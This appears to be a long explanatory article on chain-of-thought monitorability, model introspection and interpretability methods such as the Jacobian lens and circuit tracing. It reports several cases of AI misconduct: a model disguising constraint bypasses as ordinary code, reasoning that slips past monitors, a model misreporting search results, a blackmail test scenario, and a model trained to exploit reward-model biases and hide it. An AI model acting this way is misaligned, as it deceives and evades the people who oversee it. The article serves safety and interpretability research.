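Oddly, Astra's final answers in that setting cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. Across the whole suite, a monitor that saw only the answers and actions did better on average with Astra than with Sol. Some of this improvement came from Astra being more open, and some came from quirks of the tests. In general, monitors that could read the reasoning still did much better than those that couldn't. A model's actions often don't show whether a poor result was an honest mistake.

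Reliability can also depend on wording. In coding tasks that couldn't be completed within the rules, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organization. OpenAI doesn't take this as proof of deliberate concealment, but a reader would learn less from Astra's version. The monitor in these tests was GPT-5.6 Sol, which may also have been better at interpreting reasoning written in its own style.

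OpenAI also tested Astra with its reasoning switched off and found that it could complete many more tasks than earlier models could under the same restriction. These included tasks that require the model to answer immediately with a number, so it can't work through the problem in its answer. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that Astra's time horizon without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

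In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra had to name the official known as the masked man on the white horse while following an instruction to think about anything else. Its chain of thought describes sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug by the window, and then it answers correctly. Astra didn't need to write anything to recall the name, so its chain of thought revealed nothing about how it did so. Astra is also much better than earlier models at following instructions about how its reasoning should look, such as using only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, it succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

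OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning that a task requires inside unrelated text. It attributes the overall decline to Astra's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps. Both explanations are consistent with a model using its written reasoning as a scratchpad, since it has more freedom over text it doesn't need. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't directly reward or penalize the content of Astra's chain of thought to any significant degree. Astra's control over its written reasoning and its ability to solve problems with fewer written steps increased together, but OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

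Like OpenAI, Anthropic has seen this in its own models. It found that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, can solve far more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mythos is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so the finding presumably also applies to Fable, which is open to everyone.

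### Reliability has to be measured again for each model

METR's reassuring result, three doubtful cases in 21,272, applies to clues that the tested models couldn't use without writing. Those clues vary by model. If a newer model can count the letters in a Latin phrase without writing, that clue moves from the group that requires a chain of thought to the trivial group, where models often didn't mention the clue. The old figure would still be correct for the old models, but it would no longer apply to how the new one handles that clue.

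A reader can therefore put most trust in the parts of a chain of thought that the model demonstrably needed. Running the same kind of task with the reasoning switched off tests this. If the model then fails, it probably relied on the written steps, and a mistake in them is a good candidate for the cause of a wrong answer. If it still succeeds, the text may be accurate, but there is no longer reason to think so on the grounds that the model needed it. Outsiders can't always run this test; OpenAI, for example, has no plans to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off.

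Migrating a large program or proving a theorem takes many dependent steps, so even a very capable model will have to write some of them down. Choosing between two job applicants or approving a loan may take only a few steps, so a capable model may be able to decide without writing anything, even though people have a strong claim to an explanation of these decisions.

Asking for longer reasoning helped in the OpenAI settings where brevity was the problem, but it didn't bring out the patient's opinion. OpenAI says it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It is looking at training that encourages informative reasoning, and at monitoring activations, where the steps a model no longer writes down must still take place.

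## Can a model report on its own internal states?

When a model answers without writing down its steps, someone can still ask what they were. A truthful reply would require introspection, a self-report that is true because the internal state it describes caused it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) divide introspection into accuracy (the report matches what the model does) and grounding (the report arises from the process it describes).

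A model's report about its internal states can be accurate even if it isn't based on those states. Suppose a model that assesses loans reports that it gave debt the most weight, and tests of its decisions confirm this. Its training data included a lot of text about how lenders decide, so it could have produced the same report without any access to its own activations. If further training made it weigh postcodes most heavily, it might still report that debt mattered most. To test introspection, researchers therefore have to ask about something the model could not have guessed, or change the internal state and check whether the report changes too.

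People, too, can be wrong about why they made a choice. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with general theories about cause and effect, which an onlooker could apply just as well.

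The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache also mention choice blindness in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). In the best-known experiment, researchers asked people which of two faces they preferred, secretly handed them the photograph of the other face, and asked why they had chosen it. Many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Dehaene and Naccache think people do have genuine introspection, but mostly of slow, step-by-step thinking.

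### Predicting oneself

A model with private access to facts about itself should predict its own behaviour better than another model, even one trained on records of that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward*. They gave a model a hypothetical prompt and asked about a property of the answer it would give, such as the second character. They trained each model on such questions about itself, and trained a different model on the same facts about it.

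Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly about 48% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly about 32% of the time. When a model's behaviour was deliberately changed, its predictions changed to match. However, models were better at predicting themselves only on simple tasks.

A model could get this advantage by starting to work out its answer and reading off the second character. This reruns the decision, which shows what the model would choose but not why. Similarity between models can also look like self-knowledge. Atkinson and colleagues cite work by Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) on judgements about language, where models seemed better at describing themselves largely because similar models describe each other well.

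### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed a model's internal state directly. To find a direction that represents a concept, Lindsey recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" that concept and subtracted the average activation for many other concepts. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its activations, added a concept's direction in some trials but not in others, and asked the model whether it noticed a thought and what it was about.

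The word appeared nowhere in the text, so the model could not have worked it out from general knowledge. The model also had to report the injection before writing anything about the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the concept from its own words. With the injection at the most effective layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. When Lindsey injected nothing, the model almost never reported an injected thought.

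At these rates, a yes is much more informative than a no. If 50 of 100 trials included an injection, the model would report about ten of the injections and miss about 40. Almost every yes would be correct, but about 40 of its 90 no answers would be wrong.

The surrounding wording can also change a model's reports. In Szeider's experiment, models rated their own "aversiveness" during an impossible task, and the ratings fell after they used a tool that supposedly reset their processing. A neutral tool for checking the system's status had less effect in all four models. For Claude Opus 4.5, ratings fell by 1.48 points after the reset tool and not at all after the neutral one.

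Szeider then kept the soothing description of the reset tool but gave the tool a plain response. Ratings still fell by 1.29 points on average, so the description alone was enough to produce the effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 still showed the effect when instructed to rate only progress on the task, while Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool. Szeider compares this to the placebo effect, in which a patient who reports less pain after a sugar pill may really be in less pain. Even if the models' reports were accurate in this way, falling ratings did not indicate progress, because none of the 200 runs succeeded.

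### When a learned preference becomes reportable

Atkinson and colleagues built a test in which they knew the correct report and common sense could not supply it. They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about some product. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might be choosing a washing machine, with one weight for noise, another for price, and so on. A character values an option $x$ at

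$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i x_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the weight on feature $i$ and $x_i$ is the value of that feature, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers trained models to choose between two products as each character would, without ever stating the weights.

The researchers then estimated the weights from a model's choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it had weighted each feature. The correlation between the two sets of weights measures how faithful the reports are. Early in training, Qwen3-32B already chose well, with a correlation of 0.82 between the weights implied by its choices and the true ones, but the faithfulness of its reports was only 0.25. Later in training, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers never trained the model to report its preferences, so its reports became more faithful through more practice at choosing.

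This is probably because the model came to store the preferences in earlier layers. Training had added a small set of weights to every layer. By removing these a few layers at a time, the researchers found that the later, faithful version relied on layers five or six places earlier in the network. Layers run in order, so a preference stored in too late a layer may not be available to the parts of the network that produce the report. A smaller model, Qwen3-14B, could not report its preferences faithfully after the researchers trained all 40 layers, but did markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

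To look for a shared cause, they trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported faithfully. In the faithful models, the added weights that mattered most for choosing and those that mattered most for reporting were both at layer 38. In the unfaithful models, those for reporting were also at layer 38, but those for choosing were at layer 49. The patterns for choosing and reporting had an average similarity score of 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. They also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than unfaithful ones to restore the same amount.

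This test checks grounding without anyone reading the report. It cannot yet certify an individual model, because the two groups' scores overlap and real decisions are rarely a sum of five terms. The delay also did not appear in Gemma-4 31B, although a faithful version of that model relied on similarly early layers. Atkinson and colleagues add that a faithful model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but do not come from the process they describe.

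### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for internal representations that a model can put into words, then tested what else the model uses them for. Their method is called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, and most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it lists how much each number in the model's final activation changes when a number in an earlier activation changes slightly. For each layer $\ell$, the researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 prompts:

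$$J_\ell = \operatorname{average}\; \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)} \quad \text{over all prompts and all pairs } t \le t'.$$

Here $t$ is the position of the earlier activation, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and apply the model's own last step, the unembedding $W_U$, which turns a final activation into a score for every token:

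$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

The norm function rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that this activation makes the model more likely, on average, to write now or later.

Averaging across contexts separates a pattern's general effect on the model's likelihood of saying a word from effects that occur in only one text. Suppose one pattern raises the score of "spider" by 3 in every context, while another raises it by 9 in half of them and lowers it by 9 in the rest. Their average effects are 3 and 0, so the lens detects only the first pattern.

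An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding without the Jacobian. It works well near the end of the network but less well in earlier layers. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two methods on the small open model Gemma 3 4B, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, then showed words such as "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

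Each token has a J-lens vector, which is a direction in the model's activation space. The J-space is the set of activations that are sums of a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25. The researchers split an activation into the closest such sum, which is its J-space part, and a remainder. The J-space is therefore not a separate region of the network or a particular group of neurons. In Sonnet 4.5, it has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers, after which the lens mostly shows the next word.

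### Swapping one concept for another

A word in the J-lens readout might play no part in the answer, so Gurnee and colleagues also intervened. They measured how strongly an activation pointed along the J-lens vectors of two words, exchanged the two amounts, and left the rest of the activation alone. With the two vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the new activation is

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h,$$

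where $c$ contains the two amounts, $V^{+}$ is the matrix that measures them, and $\sigma$ exchanges them.

In one experiment, researchers asked a model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared strongly in the J-lens just before the model answered, and its answer was soccer. When the researchers swapped soccer for rugby in the J-space, the answer changed to rugby. The model's report therefore depended on what was in the J-space.

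The part of the activation outside the J-space had far less effect on such reports. The researchers extracted a direction for each concept using Lindsey's method, without the J-lens, and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5% of trials, and in none when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers.

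They also repeated Lindsey's test by injecting single J-lens vectors while the model read the question, and the model named the concept in most trials. A small group of attention heads carries J-space content between positions in the text. Disabling these heads cut the success rate from 54% to 9%, while disabling randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

The same test shows where a false report might come from. The researchers injected nothing, but they started the model's reply for it with a claim that it had detected a thought. The model's most likely next word was "elephant". The J-lens had already shown "elephant" while the model was reading the prompt, so the word may well have come from the model's internal state even though nobody had injected it.

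Other swaps changed steps that the model never wrote down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens on the way to that answer. Swapping spider for ant changed the answer to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model used the animal before it had computed the number, and that the swaps didn't work just because the vector for "spider" contained some of the vector for "eight".

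The J-space can also contain plans. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote a second line ending in "the coming fight", and "fight" was in the J-space before the model began that line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead. If the model explained that it wrote "morning" because the line was going to end in "light", that explanation would be true.

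When the researchers swapped France for China, the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Several kinds of question can therefore draw on one representation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, suggests this may be because many more components of the network read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, about a hundred times as many in some places. The swaps often failed, though. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, they produced the right new answer 76 times, and 101 times at double strength. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-lens to begin with.

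### What the model says and what it writes

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish without naming the language. They gave it several tasks that depended on the language, then repeated them after replacing Spanish with French in the J-space.

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
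| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers about the language on essentially every trial, but had almost no effect on continuing the passage or noticing the inserted sentence.

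The model evidently represents the language of the passage in more than one way. Its reports about the language depend on the J-space, but its writing in that language depends on something else. The two normally agree, so if the model reports that it continued in Spanish because the passage was Spanish, the explanation is accurate. It isn't fully grounded, though, because the representation behind it isn't the one that produced the Spanish text.

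The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all the tasks, including those the swap did not affect. Someone who read only the J-space could have wrongly concluded that the model used this representation to continue the passage.

Some information enters the J-space only when a question requires it. A model that continues text with a fixed line width must track how many characters are in each line. Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines in about the right place without any numbers appearing in the J-space, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46, or 65 after the swap. When they asked only for the first letter of the number word, it answered F, or S after the swap.

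Asking a model to explain its behaviour afterwards can bring information into the J-space that wasn't there when the model acted. The model's answer may then be correct, but it doesn't show that the original behaviour depended on the J-space.

### What a model loses without its J-space

The J-space never explained more than 10% of the variance in the model's activations. About 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once in the middle layers, but many of them corresponded to related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the J-space contained only about six of the words read so far at any point.

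To see which abilities depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. At the strongest setting, accuracy on questions like the spider one fell from near-perfect to almost zero. Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5 at summarizing, translating and writing sonnets. The altered Sonnet could still judge the sentiment of a text, find answers in a passage and answer multiple-choice exam questions about as well as before.

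The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. This fits the idea that the chain of thought acts as a scratchpad, because a model does not have to keep a step in its J-space once it has written it down.

The multiple-choice result may also matter for hint tests, many of which use multiple-choice questions. If a model can answer these questions without its J-space, it may also be able to follow some hints without its J-space, and then be unable to mention those hints. The experiment included no hints, so this is only a possibility.

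*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proves that the directions the J-lens favours can explain arbitrarily little or much of the variance, so the 10% figure doesn't mean that a model can report a tenth of its reasons. The swaps and removals are better evidence of what the J-space does.

### Reportable but not reported

A model doesn't necessarily mention what is in its J-space. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.5 searched for recent research and received fabricated results in which Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. It ignored them in its reply and described invented progress instead. While it read the results, its J-space contained "fake", "fraud" and "injection", as in prompt injection (text planted to manipulate a model).

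An experiment with Sonnet 4.5 resembles the one on choice blindness. The researchers asked the model to choose between outcomes with no obviously right answer, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option it had previously rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model still argued for the option the researchers had picked for it. When they made it begin with a factual error or a choice that clearly didn't fit someone else's preferences, it argued for the mistake only 3% of the time.

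The researchers also tested whether unstated content could affect a decision. Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it said this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13. In most of the others it still refused on ethical grounds. Ethics was therefore a real reason for its good behaviour, but an explanation that mentioned only ethics would sometimes have left out the model's recognition that the scenario was a test.

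### Limits and criticism

The J-lens can identify only concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, and an idea with no short name may not appear clearly. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other. If "debt", "income" and "reject" all appeared before a loan decision, we wouldn't know whether the model rejected the application because the debt was too high for the income or for another reason. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers. They also don't know whether the first third of the network lacks reportable content or the lens fails to detect it.

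Ostrow and colleagues identify a less obvious bias. They show that the strength with which the average Jacobian responds to a direction $v$ is

$$\|Jv\| = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v),$$

where $a$ is the average size of the direction's effect, $\rho_\tau$ measures how steady the effect is over later positions in the text, and $\rho_c$ measures how similar it is across contexts. Both $\rho$ values run from 0 to 1. A direction with an effect of 10 that varies greatly between contexts ($\rho_c = 0.1$) would score 1 if $\rho_\tau = 1$, while one with an effect of only 2 that is nearly constant ($\rho_c = 0.9$) would score 1.8. In four open models, the directions that the J-lens favoured were steadier and more consistent than random ones, as the theory predicts. The lens could therefore miss a strong influence that works differently from case to case, such as a postcode that helps some applicants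 and harms others.

Other criticism concerns the comparison with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain makes information conscious by sharing it among many specialized processes. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, Erik Hoel argues that the theory would be scientifically trivial if it were reduced to reportability. Gurnee and colleagues selected the J-lens vectors for their effect on words, so some link with verbal reports was inevitable, but this selection doesn't explain why the same vectors affect unspoken steps such as the spider, or why swapping them leaves the Spanish text unchanged. The experiments do not settle whether models have subjective experiences.

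In *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, Hoel also objects that the older logit lens already finds much of the same structure. Gurnee and colleagues agree that it does, though less reliably. In one test, they used both lenses on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and conceal this aim. The J-lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on unrelated questions, while the logit lens showed neither.

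Most of the evidence still comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. The Hugging Face article reproduced the spider readout on Gemma but not the swap. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited.

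### Causes a model cannot state

When a self-explanation leaves out a cause, the model may have been able to report it but didn't, or the cause may have acted entirely outside the J-space. In the second case, asking the model to be honest may not help, because the process that writes the report may have no access to the cause.

In the model that approved slightly more loans when an application mentioned a minority religion, researchers could look for the religion in the J-space and swap it for another. If the swap changed the decisions as editing the application does, the influence was probably reportable, and researchers would still need to get the model to mention it. Training that works through the J-space might help. If only editing the application changed the decisions, the influence probably didn't pass through the J-space, although the J-lens might also have failed to detect it.

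Gurnee and colleagues suspect that behaviour can bypass the J-space once training has made it automatic enough. A model trained on thousands of loan decisions might then make them without using the J-space, as Sonnet 4.5 does when it continues a Spanish text. However, in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, further practice had the opposite effect and made the model's preferences reportable. Gurnee and colleagues say they can't predict whether a model will use the J-space for a given task.

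Pranav Viswanath repeated Lindsey's experiment on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, injecting the part of each concept inside the J-space separately from the part outside it. The model reported no injection whenever the part outside was injected. Using a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into text, Viswanath found that this part still had causal effects. A model could likewise be wrong when it reports that religion did not affect a loan decision, even if nothing in its J-space contradicts the report.

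## Can researchers trace the computation behind an answer?

When a model can't state what caused its answer, researchers can try to find the cause by following the computation from the prompt to the answer. Probes and J-space swaps mostly test for concepts that someone has already thought of, such as a religion or an animal. Tracing a computation means finding steps that nobody has guessed and working out how each one led to the next.

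### Splitting activations into components

Many neurons, the individual units inside an MLP, respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to trace a computation through them. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to overlap.

Suppose an activation had two numbers but the model had to represent three concepts. It could give each concept its own direction, with 120 degrees between them. When the activation points along the first direction with a strength of 1, its reading along each of the others is −0.5. Treating negative readings as zero leaves only the right concept. When two concepts are active, their readings drop to 0.5, and when all three are active, every reading is zero. Overlapping concepts can therefore be separated only if few are active at once.

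A sparse autoencoder relies on this. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list of components $a$, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation as $\hat{h}$. Training typically minimizes something like

$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i,$$

where the first term penalizes a poor copy and the second, with strength $\lambda$, penalizes having many active components. As Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out, nothing in this training rewards components that people can understand. Many turn out to be understandable anyway. A person or a language model reads the texts on which a component is most active and gives it a label, such as "Texas".

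Researchers usually test a component's label by how well it predicts when the component will be active in other texts. Šekrst and Geld note that this test can't distinguish what the component does from something that merely goes along with it. For example, a component labelled "debt" in a model that assesses loans might respond to anxious wording, which often appears in applications from people in debt. The label would predict the component's activity well for those applications, but not for one written cheerfully by someone with large debts.

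### From components to a graph

A sparse autoencoder can list what is active at one point in a model, but not how one component led to another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a different network, a cross-layer transcoder, to do the job of the model's MLPs using components that are easier to read. At each layer $\ell$ it computes

$$a_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(W^{\text{enc}}_\ell h'_\ell), \qquad \hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W^{\text{dec}}_{k \to \ell}\, a_k.$$

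Here $h'_\ell$ is the MLP's input activation, JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}_\ell$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. Because of the sum, a component from an early layer can contribute directly to every later layer.

Researchers build a replacement model by substituting the transcoder for the MLPs. In tests on a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The researchers excluded easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident.

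To study one particular prompt, they add correction terms that make up the difference between the replacement and the original. They also fix the attention patterns, which determine where each position gets its information, at the original model's values. The replacement then gives exactly the same output on that prompt, and the direct effects of components on one another simply add up. If component $s$ has activity $a_s$ and a connection of strength $w_{s \to t}$ to component $t$, the total input to $t$ is

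$$\sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

Each term is one arrow in an attribution graph. If a "say Austin" component received 4 from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 1 from a correction term, half of its input would come from "Texas". Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes and arrows that have little influence on the answer. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the smaller graph accounts for about 20% less of the model's behaviour. Researchers then group similar components by hand.

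The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers change the same components in the original model and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million components. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". It could have worked out the state first or memorized the whole sentence.

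In the graph's longer path, "Dallas" components activated "Texas" components, "capital" activated "say a capital", and "Texas" and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin". The graph also had a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypassed "Texas".

The researchers then suppressed groups of components in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Finally, they replaced the "Texas" components with the "California" components from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

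If the model had only memorized that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have produced the capital of California. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" would therefore be a largely faithful explanation, though it omits the shortcut. *ADAG* (2026) cites research that found a very similar two-step computation in another model, Llama 3.1 8B.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

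Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It uses two main paths in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer, going from "something near 36 plus something near 60" to "the sum is near 92". The other finds the last digit. A component for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which works like an entry in a memorized table, leads to "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

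The researchers asked the model for the sum in one word and then asked how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools.

| Part of the task | What the model computed | What it wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | A memorized pattern, 6 and 9 give 5 | 6 + 9 = 15, so carry the 1 |
| Rest of the number | A separate estimate, near 92 | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 |
| Answer | The number near 92 that ends in 5 | 95 |

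The graph for the one-word answer contained the same kinds of components as the graph for the plain sum, so the model hadn't switched to the school method for this conversation.

This is the clearest example of the gap between what a model computes and what it reports. In a hint test, researchers usually know only one cause of the answer, but here they can compare the model's explanation with an account of the steps it used. The explanation is plausible and its arithmetic is correct, so checking the sum would not reveal that the model had computed the answer differently.

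Researchers could further distinguish the two methods by replacing the last-digit component with one for "ends in 1 plus ends in 2". If the model used the school method, the last digit would become 3 with nothing to carry, giving 83. If it used the parallel paths, the estimate near 92 would remain, giving 93.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the gap to how the model learned each skill. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments improved its predictions. They describe the model as lacking insight into its own ability. The experiment doesn't quite prove that the model had no access to its method, because it might have had access and still given the textbook answer. In either case, the actual computation didn't produce the report, so the explanation doesn't meet the second condition for trustworthiness.

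The last-digit component is also active outside arithmetic problems. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which appeared in 1995. The model apparently combined the volume number with the approximate year the journal began, although a reader would probably assume it had remembered the date. When the researchers replaced the component with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year became 1998.

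In another case, the model had a target answer before it began its chain of thought. The graph showed that the model worked backwards from the target to invent an intermediate value that would lead to it, although it wrote the steps in the usual order.

### When several paths lead to one answer

Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths in almost every prompt they studied, which can make it difficult to identify a single reason for an answer. One of their models had been trained to exploit known biases of reward models, including a supposed preference for recipes with chocolate. It answered "Chocolate" when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup.

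The components for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to this answer. Most of the support came from paths that seemed to link any recipe with chocolate, without involving the idea of a reward model. But when the researchers pushed the bias components in the opposite direction, the answer changed to "vegetables".

A small contribution can change the answer when two options have close scores. If chocolate scores 10, with 8 points from habit and 2 from the reward-model biases, and vegetables score 9, removing either contribution would make vegetables win. An explanation that cited only habit would therefore leave out a cause that changed the answer.

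### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even these cover only a small part of what the model was doing.

The correction terms are one reason, because they have no readable content and the graph doesn't show where they came from. In one representative graph, readable components supplied about 80% of the input to the important nodes, but the researchers could trace only 61% of the influence on the output back to the prompt. Gaps compound along a path, so losing a fifth at each of two steps leaves 64%. When a user scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were correction terms, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

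Making a graph small enough to read leaves out more of the computation. For a prompt about an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues found that a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while one with 27 nodes scored 0.58.

The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph can show what information attention moved but not why. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the "B" to a component that responds to text following "(B)", but it didn't show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. This limits how much the graphs can add to hint tests.

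The replacement model may also reach the right answer through different steps from the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects one layer later had a similarity of about 0.8 out of 1, but the differences grew over later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment with a toy model whose computation was known. The transcoder could turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps while matching the toy model's behaviour, and the usual penalty on active components encouraged this. A graph with no intermediate step is therefore weak evidence that the original model took none. The Dallas result is more reliable because the swap changed the original model's output, although the components used for the swap still came from the transcoder.

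Reading a graph takes skill and time. Lindsey and colleagues say a trained person can sometimes spot the key mechanism in under ten minutes, but the transcoder has to be trained first, and researchers still have to label, group and test the components for each prompt. Šekrst and Geld argue that this does not scale to models that people use billions of times a day. *ADAG* reduces this work by automating the grouping and labelling, and Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe versions of the method that other researchers can run on open models such as Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

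Automation makes it more important to check whether the results mean anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis showed apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal methods can likewise produce sensible-looking explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is.

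### Two laboratories change their aims

These difficulties helped persuade Google DeepMind's interpretability team to stop aiming for a complete account of how networks work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) reported that progress towards that goal, including the team's own, had been disappointing. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour the team now cared about, in which large models act over many steps and write long chains of thought. The team decided to choose problems that matter for safety, start with the simplest method that might work, and measure its progress on concrete tasks.

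Sparse autoencoders were their main example. The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these networks rebuilt activations, without knowing how useful each improvement was. When it tried using them for practical tasks, the results were often poor. For instance, the researchers had expected classifiers built on a few readable components to handle unfamiliar data better, but this was mostly false. They still consider sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

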